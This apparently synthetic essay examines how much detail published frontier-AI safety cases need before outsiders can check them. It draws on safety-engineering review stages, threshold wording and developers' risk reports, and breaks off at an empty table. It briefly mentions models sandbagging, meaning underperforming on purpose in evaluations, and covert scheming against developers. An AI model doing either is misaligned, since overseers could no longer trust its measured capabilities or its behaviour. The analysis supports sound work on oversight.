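# How much detail a published AI safety argument needs before outsiders can check it

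## What a safety argument is and what checking one involves

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system use evidence to argue, in an organised way, that it is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft designers and railway companies write safety cases, usually for a regulator. In recent years, companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have begun to publish similar arguments. Their readers include many people with no regulatory role and no inside knowledge of the company. How well these readers can check an argument depends on how finely the company breaks it down and how much of the evidence it publishes.

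### Claims, reasoning, evidence and context

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The reasoning is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of certain capability "red lines". The evidence includes a consultation with experts about where those lines lie, a report by outside testers, and test results and the script that produced them. The context covers who has access, which safeguards run, and how much the model can improve before someone must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

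The top claim of a safety argument is about an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" doesn't qualify because it describes a process, and a model can still be dangerous when the process goes well. Buhl and colleagues also say that a reviewer should presume the system is unsafe until the author's argument convinces them otherwise.

Older forms of assurance also had claims and evidence, but they lacked explicit reasoning, according to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). An industry standard generally lists the evidence to produce but not the reasons that evidence should be enough. In a structured safety case, the author spells out the reasoning step by step. Each step supports one claim with evidence or smaller claims, and together the steps form something like a tree. Engineers draw these trees in two main notations, Goal Structuring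 Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A safety case isn't proof, because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. The evidence gives strong support at best, and Rushby finds no generally accepted way to measure how strong. A reviewer therefore looks for the place where the support is weakest.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. After the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, the British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should control it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Disasters at chemical plants in Flixborough and Seveso spread the idea. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based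 safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in Britain then fell by more than 75% within a decade, although Buhl and colleagues caution that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Researchers and governments brought the idea to AI. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a programme of safety case sketches. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included versions of the idea in their plans for more capable models. Full cases remained out of reach because, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, researchers do not yet know how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe.

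### The documents AI developers publish

An AI developer's argument for safety is usually spread over several documents. The most general is the safety framework, a company-wide policy in which the developer names the capabilities it worries about, the thresholds at which it will act and the safeguards it then intends to use. A safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that its author must give a reason to believe that models below the framework's thresholds are safe, as well as showing that the model stays below them.

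Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. They also draw conclusions in the card. For example, Anthropic (2026) gave an overall rating of the risk from misalignment in the card for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

A risk report is broader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally, and gives the company's reasoning about how capabilities, threats and safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a structured safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims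 each, followed by a section on limitations.

There are still few published arguments about a single risk with a stated top claim and scope. Google DeepMind has published one on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, excluding threats centred on people who intend harm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes risk reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. When developers report on themselves, it matters a great deal who could notice a mistake.

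### Falsifiable by whom

A claim is falsifiable for a given reviewer if that reviewer could obtain an observation that would refute it. The definition has to include the reviewer because the same claim can be easy for one person to refute and impossible for another.

Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August risk report to describe a gap in that protection from May 2025 to April 2026. Suppose the company had claimed during those eleven months that the classifiers covered every conversation. An engineer with the logs could have shown that the claim was false, but a member of the public would have had no way to check it. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

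Three kinds of reviewer matter for published AI safety arguments. The first is the public reader, who has the text and, once the company releases the model, can also test the model. This access is useful because anyone who gets a released model to do what its safeguards should prevent has refuted a claim about those safeguards. Public readers can't check claims about training, internal use or unreleased models.

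A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement sees more than the public does. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers its risk report with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require, asks them for public comments within 30 days and expects to spend some time on follow-up questions. The reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on similar terms when it reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The weakness of the arrangement is that the developer chooses the reviewer and decides what to share beyond the report. In Anthropic's case, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer. The policy also requires Anthropic to arrange a full review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers models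 above a high capability threshold and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines a report as significantly redacted if the cuts prevent an outsider who has only the published text from judging whether its conclusions are right.

A regulator with legal powers need not rely on goodwill. In Britain, for example, an offshore operator could not lawfully go ahead until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Few comparable powers exist for AI so far. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation.

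### The staged review

The most practical guidance for these reviewers comes from safety engineering. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), now in its third version, describes how to review an argument in stages. It lists "at least" four steps (comprehension, well-formedness, expressive sufficiency, and criticism and defeat) and then adds a fifth, an audit of the evidence.

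The first four steps are in order of both necessity and difficulty, and SCSC advises reviewers to consider stopping if one of them fails. Later steps take more effort and expertise, and missing information causes false alarms in them. For instance, an argument can look weak under criticism only because its author never explained it properly.

In the comprehension step, the reviewer identifies the main claims, reasoning, assumptions, context and evidence. The reviewer needs only the whole argument in intelligible form, but authors often fail to supply it. SCSC complains that reviewers have to perform "industrial archaeology" to dig the argument out. Rushby quotes three safety researchers, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who in 1995 found that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied. They often found a convincing argument, but they had to piece it together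 themselves. The reviewer should also catch superficial arguments at this step, meaning those that look like safety cases but contain no valid claims. A reviewer who continues without an intelligible argument ends up testing their own reconstruction, which the author can disown.

To check whether an argument is well-formed, a reviewer needs to see every claim and every link between claims, but not yet the evidence. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims, evidence with no visible purpose and fragments that connect to nothing. Software can do some of this. An author may also leave a claim open on purpose, and GSN has a symbol for that. Redactions need not prevent the check if readers can see where material was removed. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a line for an appendix that the company redacted, so readers at least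 know that something is missing. If part of the argument does not connect to the top claim, there is little point in asking whether the author has explained the connection well.

Contradictions also show up at this level, though SCSC's examples don't include them. The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 put alignment risk at "low" where the body of the card had "very low", a mismatch any careful reader could have caught. Anthropic corrected the summary in June 2026.

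A clean diagram is weak evidence of a good argument, however. Haddon-Cave is the judge who investigated the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and the 14 people aboard. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls GSN drawings that were yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

The third step, expressive sufficiency, checks whether the author has said enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. The reviewer needs to see why each group of smaller claims is supposed to establish the larger one, and what the terms mean. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for example, perfect test results might establish that the model crosses none of the red lines, but someone still has to explain why a model below the lines has less than a one in ten million chance per year of killing a thousand people. Until the author does so,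 the reviewer cannot tell a bad inference from an unstated one, so SCSC has reviewers settle the matter before they begin any criticism. SCSC assumes that the reviewer can demand the explanation. A regulator can, and a reviewer under an agreement can ask for it. A public reader usually has to stop here and report, as a finding, that nobody can assess the argument as published.

During criticism and defeat, the reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC suggests several questions. Does the argument draw a conclusion about all hazards from evidence about only some of them? Do two pieces of evidence rest on the same flawed model of the system? Does the claim hold only in an absurdly narrow setting ("The system is safe on Tuesdays")? Does the argument use evidence about a process in place of evidence about the product? Did the tests use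 an earlier version of the system? Does the system meet its target comfortably or only just?

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much checking a public breakdown makes possible. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training that the current models went through, and an assessment of their behaviour. None of the four supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely", so the parent claim is stronger than any of its supports. That reasoning can be sound, since several independent reasons for doubt add up, but it fails to the extent that the four share a blind spot. The first subclaim also raises the question of misalignment in the earlier models. Readers can raise these questions from the headings alone,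 but answering them requires detail about how Anthropic produced each piece of evidence.

A reviewer may also know something that the author left out. SCSC describes two ways such knowledge can defeat an argument, and treats both under the evidence audit. Rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion. For example, an incident report that records a certain failure rebuts the claim that the failure has never occurred. Undercutting leaves the premise intact but shows that it doesn't support the conclusion. In SCSC's example, an observer sees a car doing 80 mph and concludes that its driver is speeding, then learns that the car is on a private road, so its speed no longer shows that the driver is breaking the limit. A faulty speedometer would instead be a problem with the premise itself, which the audit should also check. Elsewhere in the same standard, SCSC uses both terms in another sense, an inconsistency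 it admits and promises to fix.

An outsider generally needs a fact from inside a company to rebut a claim about what happened there, whereas undercutting an inference requires seeing the inference and knowing the field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is closer to undercutting. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This judgement does not require believing that the risk is high. Undercutting can also be too easy, since some further circumstance could in theory upset any argument that falls short of proof. SCSC therefore asks reviewers to use judgement and not to seek a certainty that no author can provide.

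The last step is to audit the evidence. The reviewer checks that the records exist, that they support the author's claims, and that their source is trustworthy. For example, if an author writes that the team has closed every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer reads the log. Nimrod is an example of what happens when nobody checks the evidence. According to Haddon-Cave, the aircraft's safety case took four years and several hundred thousand pounds to produce, and it concluded that the aircraft was safe even though 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had no proper mitigation. Haddon-Cave also found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process instead of substance.

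Anthropic's June changes to its system card include a small example of a fault at this level. The company had described a change to how one benchmark was graded, but the scores it published came from runs made before that change was in place. The text was consistent and the scores looked ordinary, so only someone who compared the description with the actual runs could have noticed.

How much of this material belongs in the published document is a separate question. Lord Cullen, worried about bureaucratic safety cases, thought a case need only indicate the methods used and where to find the details. That is sensible when the reader is an inspector with access to those details, but a public reader of an AI company's report cannot check a reference to an internal document. Even the reviewers under Anthropic's policy have no explicit brief to check the underlying records. The company asks them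 about the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, their disagreements and the redactions.

| Step | Detail the reviewer needs | Fault the step can find |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The whole argument in intelligible form | No identifiable claims or reasoning |
| Well-formedness | Every claim and link, with gaps marked | Circularity, unsupported claims, stray evidence, contradictions |
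| Expressive sufficiency | The reason for each inference; definitions and scope | Unexplained steps, unclear terms |
| Criticism and defeat | What the evidence covers, how the developer produced it, and by what margin it meets the target | Inferences too weak for the conclusion |
| Audit of evidence | The underlying records and their origin | Missing, misreported, selective or untrustworthy evidence |

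## Wording a claim or threshold so that it can fail

A reviewer can refute a claim only if its wording rules something out. "The model gives novices no meaningful help with weapons" rules out very little, because the author can decide what counts as meaningful after seeing the test results. Such wording is most harmful in a safety framework's thresholds, since developers often argue that a model is safe because it falls below one. Better tests won't make that argument easier to check if nobody can say where the threshold lies.

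### Ambiguity, vagueness and oversimplification

An ambiguous claim has several definite meanings, so an author can defend it by switching to another meaning when one fails. SCSC gives the example of a warning light that must flash "momentarily", which means briefly to a British engineer and soon to an American one. Grammar can also make a claim ambiguous. SCSC counts at least five correct readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", because the safe thing could be the software's requirements, the system's requirements or the work of developing them, among others.

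AI developers have written ambiguous thresholds too. In February 2026, Anthropic set one for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers spotted a problem with the wording from the published text alone. After they raised it, Anthropic (2026) conceded in April that the phrase could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so AI could meet the second meaning without meeting the first. Anthropic settled on the first meaning.

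SCSC lists fourteen words that it calls "essentially meaningless" without a definition, including "appropriate", "effective", "normal", "often" and "timely". An author who uses one should add its precise meaning "in verifiable terms", so that a reviewer knows what to check. The words that AI developers use most, such as "meaningful", "significant" and "severe", are not on the list, but they also need definitions and only sometimes get them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind's published case on scheming leaves "severe harm" undefined. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and leaves the numerical definitions found in some laws to separate compliance documents.

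Vagueness can also arise when a term changes meaning between one level of an argument and the next. In SCSC's example, "software" might mean a single application in one claim and everything on the computer in the claim above it. The broader claim then loses part of its support without anyone noticing. In an AI safety argument, "the model" can likewise mean the model with its safeguards, without them, or connected to tools that let it act.

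Oversimplification means claiming too much, as when an author writes that "all hazards have been mitigated" but means only the major ones. This claim is easy to refute, since one unmitigated hazard is enough. Understatement is worse for an outsider, because a claim like "some hazards have been identified" is true of almost any project. SCSC points out that such a claim adds little support to the argument.

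### Rewriting a threshold for biological weapons

OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI will not release a model above this threshold without strong safeguards.

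In an imaginary trial, two groups of 60 people attempt a task, and 12 succeed with the model's help while 3 succeed without it. Under the present wording, OpenAI could choose whether to call this meaningful assistance, and no outsider could prove it wrong either way. Six changes to the wording would fix that. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

The first change is to specify who receives the help. A basic relevant background could describe a second-year biology student or a technician with ten years of laboratory experience. If most of the 12 were technicians, a company could object that real novices had gained nothing. Anthropic's comparable threshold gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If the wording required such a degree "and no laboratory experience", successes by technicians would not count towards crossing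 the threshold, and failures by people with no scientific education would not count as reassurance.

OpenAI's wording of the comparison is already good because it names a year. Suppose the company had instead given the second group last year's chatbot, and 10 of them had succeeded. The new model would appear to help only two more people, whereas it helps nine more when compared with the tools of 2021. If the baseline moved along with the industry, each model could pass by being only slightly more helpful than the last. A drawback of the fixed date is that testers have to keep the comparison group from using today's AI-assisted search engines. Developers also haven't agreed on a date. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

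The threshold also needs to specify the task. "Create" could mean writing a correct plan or producing the agent, and no responsible tester would let volunteers produce one. A workable version is a harmless laboratory exercise that outside specialists have certified in advance as being as difficult as producing the agent. A written exam score then can't establish whether a model crosses the threshold. The certification is also a definite claim that another specialist can dispute. Companies' thresholds also cover different tasks. Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so a model that helped novices make an agent but not use it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

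The largest gap is that the threshold doesn't specify how much help a model must give to cross it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. If the wording were "raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points", the model in the imaginary trial would cross the threshold, because the success rate rose from 5% to 20%.

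A much lower threshold, such as 0.01%, would fit the danger better, because even that share of a million novices is a hundred people. But no practical trial could show that the success rate was below it. If none of 60 participants succeeded, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 participants and no successes. A developer that wants to exclude such rare successes has to argue from other evidence, and outsiders should ask what that evidence is.

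The fifth change is to state how the threshold treats statistical uncertainty. With only 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise runs from about 3 to 27 points. The developer would not have to act on this result if the rule requires action only when the whole interval is above 10 points, but would have to if the rule requires action unless the whole interval is below 10 points.

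The second rule fits the presumption that Buhl and colleagues recommend, that a system is unsafe until its author shows otherwise. The rule is demanding, because even if only 4 people had succeeded with the model, against 3 without it, the interval would still reach just past 10 points and the developer would need a larger trial. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

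Last comes elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will help nobody in a trial, but that result is about its safeguards and reveals little about its capability. If 4 people succeed with the public version and 12 with a version that never refuses, the threshold should turn on the 12. Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's planned response is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. With all six changes, the threshold reads:

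> The model crosses the threshold unless a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that it raises participants' success rate by less than 10 percentage points. Participants have a science degree and no laboratory experience. They attempt an exercise that outside specialists have certified to be as hard as making a named agent. One group uses the model without its refusals and with the best tools and prompts available. The other group uses only tools that existed in 2021.

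A public reader could apply this threshold to a short summary of the trial, even if the agent and the exercise stayed secret. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could check that the exercise was as hard as the specialists certified, and a regulator could order a second trial. None of them could tell from the wording whether 10 points is the right threshold. To judge that, they would need the developer to connect the threshold to an amount of harm it is prepared to risk.

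### What twelve frameworks commit their authors to

Risk managers call that amount a risk tolerance and express it as a probability together with a severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a severity but no probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI checked twelve AI companies' frameworks for risk tolerances, among other things. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the passage or reasoning they dispute.

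Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. The gap between this combined score and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and thresholds, it is only 28% against 17%. Companies cannot fix their thresholds by copying competitors, because none has set them well. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development.

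Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. When a company doesn't state a tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders struggle to examine it. An explicit tolerance would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards. Several companies measure their risk against that of competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could gradually fall across the whole industry as a result.

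The promises to pause are even looser. For major steps such as halting development, most companies write that they "may consider" acting or will act "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final decision. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can't break its word, whether or not it pauses. Companies also tend to promise that they will develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders have nothing to assess until the danger is close. For these reasons, Stelling and colleagues conclude that readers can't easily predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate or determine whether it has kept its commitments.

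California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. A commitment to act "as appropriate" is hard to enforce, and the prospect of a fine gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer such wording.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that companies may behave better or worse than their documents suggest. Their study also predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, so the 34% applies to an older version. Alaga and colleagues at GovAI had proposed a grading rubric in 2024, with seven criteria and grades from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria of this type, such as "robustness", don't specify which practices would satisfy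 them, and many of the frameworks being graded are vague in the same way.

### The case against sharp lines

Developers have serious reasons for keeping their commitments flexible. Anthropic writes in its current policy that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It stopped naming its tests beforehand in October 2024. A fixed test can miss a new risk or give a warning far below the level that matters, and Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one. Stelling and colleagues quote a related point that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made that year, that frameworks have to deal with capabilities and risks that have not yet appeared. Another worry is that a developer that knows the pass mark could adjust the model or the test until the result lands just below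 it.

These are good arguments against fixing the test, but they are much weaker as arguments against defining what the test is meant to find out. In the rewritten threshold, the outcome is a rise in the share of novices who complete the exercise. Testers could improve their prompts, tools and exercises every month without changing that definition. A developer could still cheat through weak elicitation, which is why the wording covers elicitation. Keeping the threshold vague wouldn't prevent gaming either, because the developer could reinterpret it.

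Anthropic's experience with precise rules offers evidence for and against them. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required the company to evaluate its models every three months and keep a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the capabilities it feared. After a year, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy that the policy named. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and in one domain the evaluations had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

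Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and the three-day delay does support its complaint that rigid rules catch trivial things. It argued that the delay had even produced better evaluations. The missing buffer was more serious, because it was the margin for error. Anthropic said that current techniques could not give confident predictions about such buffers, and from then on it required only "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect a model's capabilities. It also replaced the fixed tests with a case that models are "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that Anthropic had missed the new requirement, whereas an outsider with inside information could have shown that it had missed the old one.

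### Clearer thresholds, looser consequences

Anthropic has since made its definitions more precise but its promises vaguer. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons has footnotes that supply the precision SCSC asks for. The potential harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. A "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The "small number" of specialists whom the model could replace is in the hundreds.

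Under Anthropic's current policy, outsiders can judge more easily whether the company has crossed a line than what it must do afterwards. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, but it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such a situation exists. Anthropic says it made the change because a lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace, which may be right.

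Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best test of whether precision helps. The company's models can meet it by replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic now defines almost as a formula. Progress must run at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of models by 9 over some period, so doubling the rate multiplies it by 81 over the same period. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

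Version 3.4 settled another case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools restore that pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been but no faster than before, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Stelling and colleagues had warned that without change logs and reasons, readers can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic explained this change in its changelog and published a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so readers can judge the change for themselves.

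Even with this much precision, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, a dispute that Zinner (2026) traces in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and relied on METR's published findings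 and the text of the policy.

The precise threshold didn't end the disagreement, but it gave the participants a question that better data could in principle settle, which was whether a measured quantity was slightly above or below 2. They could not have had the same argument about "meaningful" assistance. Because 1.97 is so close to 2, readers also have reason not to take much comfort from a verdict of "not crossed".

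Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it will "observe or expect" the doubling, and the word "expect" makes the threshold hard to check. On 10 November the company stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Including expectations makes sense, because by the time a trend is visible in the data, the research behind it is already over. But Anthropic did not identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date, and its redactions kept METR from communicating the forecasts. An outsider could not have refuted the determination, or an announcement that Anthropic expected no doubling. To make "expect" checkable, Anthropic would have to attach a forecast with a number and a date.

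OpenAI's framework mixes precise and loose wording in a single table. One way to meet its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement is a generational improvement in its models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The "High" threshold in the same category is worded more loosely, as a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI promised in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, to revise the framework, whose second version dates from April 2025.

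OpenAI was still judging models under the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework describes a model that can develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention". The announcement describes one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The second description is easier to satisfy because it omits the severity levels and allows occasional human help. Here the looser reading is the more cautious one, but anyone who wanted to contest the judgement would still need to know which description the assessors used.

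The consequence of crossing a threshold is harder to check than the threshold itself. At the Critical level, OpenAI's stated plan is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, when the company thought Astra might be at that level, it paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training continued in environments that met its new security requirements. Whether this followed the plan depends on three things the clause leaves open: whether a suspected crossing triggers the halt, how much "further development" covers, and when OpenAI regarded the safeguards as specified. The company can also end the halt by specifying safeguards, before anyone outside has seen whether they work.

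## Breaking a claim down and deciding where to stop

Even with a precisely worded threshold, a developer has to argue that its model stays below it. One piece of evidence is rarely enough, so the developer splits the claim into smaller ones. Where it stops splitting affects how much an outsider can check.

### The six-step method

SCSC's standard describes six steps from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis for breaking down a claim, and applies them to an imaginary factory press. The first step is to state the claim, which is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. The next is to define its terms by referring to documents about the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" can stay undefined at this step because the rest of the argument will define it.

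The author then chooses a strategy, which is a way of splitting the claim. The press argument has two strategies, one covering all identified operating hazards and the other all applicable safety standards and regulations. In the fourth step, the author states what each strategy depends on, in this case a list of hazards and a list of standards. The fifth step is to write a claim for each item on the lists, such as the claim that the press sufficiently mitigates the hazard of drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. The author returns to the first step for each new claim, and continues until they can cite evidence, which is the sixth step.

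The stopping rule is to keep splitting a claim until "no further decomposition into supporting goals is necessary" and it can rest directly on evidence. How far to go depends on the reader, and SCSC tells authors to consider how the reader is likely to respond. An engineer who knows presses may accept a claim that a newcomer would want explained. A developer that stops when its own staff are satisfied may therefore have stopped too early for outsiders.

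Claims at the same level often need to be broken down to different depths. In the press example, the claim about trapped hands splits into two: a safety cage surrounds the drive belts, and the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. The author needs only one further claim and an inspection report to support the claim about the cage. The claim about halting needs more argument, because inspecting the cage doesn't show how the controls will behave when someone opens it. To give both claims equal depth, the author would have to pad the first argument or cut the second short.

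SCSC recommends that the lowest claim assert a property of the evidence itself. For example, a reviewer can check the claim "No catastrophic single failures have been identified" by reading the analysis. "No single failure can be catastrophic" is a claim about the machine, and it could be false even if the analysis was reported accurately. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of their stricter method for building safety cases, call the first the measured claim and the second the useful claim. If the author merges them, a reviewer who finds a problem can't tell whether the author misreported the evidence or concluded too much from it. SCSC's own example doesn't follow the recommendation, because the claim directly above the inspection report is that the press design has "adequate protection features", which is a judgement about the press.

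The author should also cite the relevant section of a document, not the whole document. A long report contains many findings, so a reviewer who gets only its title has to guess which finding matters, and the author can switch to another if that one fails. The same problem arises when several documents support one claim. SCSC suggests adding a claim for each document, so that readers can see what it contributes. But it warns against overdoing this, since one reference to "unit test results" can be better than a separate claim for each of many tests.

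### Leaps of faith

Suppose the author had gone straight from "the press is acceptably safe" to "a safety cage surrounds the drive belts". Both claims could be true, but a reader wouldn't see how the cage bears on the safety of the whole press. SCSC calls this a leap of faith and compares it to a mathematician not showing their working. To fix it, the author restores the missing steps by arguing over all identified hazards, then claiming that the press mitigates the hazard of trapped hands, and only then mentioning the cage. Readers can then also see that the cage deals with only some of the three listed hazards.

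Authors also skip steps at the bottom of an argument. In another of SCSC's examples, the claim is that a plant meets a "defence in depth" requirement, and the only support is the plant's design. A reviewer could read the entire design without learning which parts of it are supposed to meet the requirement. Elsewhere in the standard, SCSC interprets the requirement more specifically as having three independent protection systems that will shut the plant down if they detect an abnormal condition. A reviewer can count the systems and look for a component they share.

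### A biological-risk claim at four levels

An author can break down the rewritten threshold from the previous section, a 10-point rise in novices' success rate, in the same way. Suppose a developer runs the trial with 200 people in each group. Fourteen people succeed with the model and ten succeed with only the tools of 2021. The rise is 2 points, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is just below 7, so the developer claims the model is below the threshold.

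This claim depends on at least four others. The figures have to be right. The participants have to be the novices that the threshold describes, and the comparison group has to have used only tools available in 2021. The exercise has to be as hard as making the agent, because if it is much too hard or much too easy, nearly everyone in both groups will get the same result. The version of the model in the trial has to be as helpful as any that a novice could obtain.

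The author can stop almost immediately on the figures, because any reader can recalculate the interval if the developer publishes the four numbers. The claim about the model's version needs much more detail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that "scaffolding", which lets a model plan and use external tools, can make a system more capable than the model alone and can even enable help that the model alone would withhold. The article also reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models add substantially to what people can already do with internet access, and mixed evidence for laboratory tasks. The versions and tools that the researchers tested determine how reassuring these results are.

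The table follows this claim down to the evidence.

| Level | Claim | Observation that would refute it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
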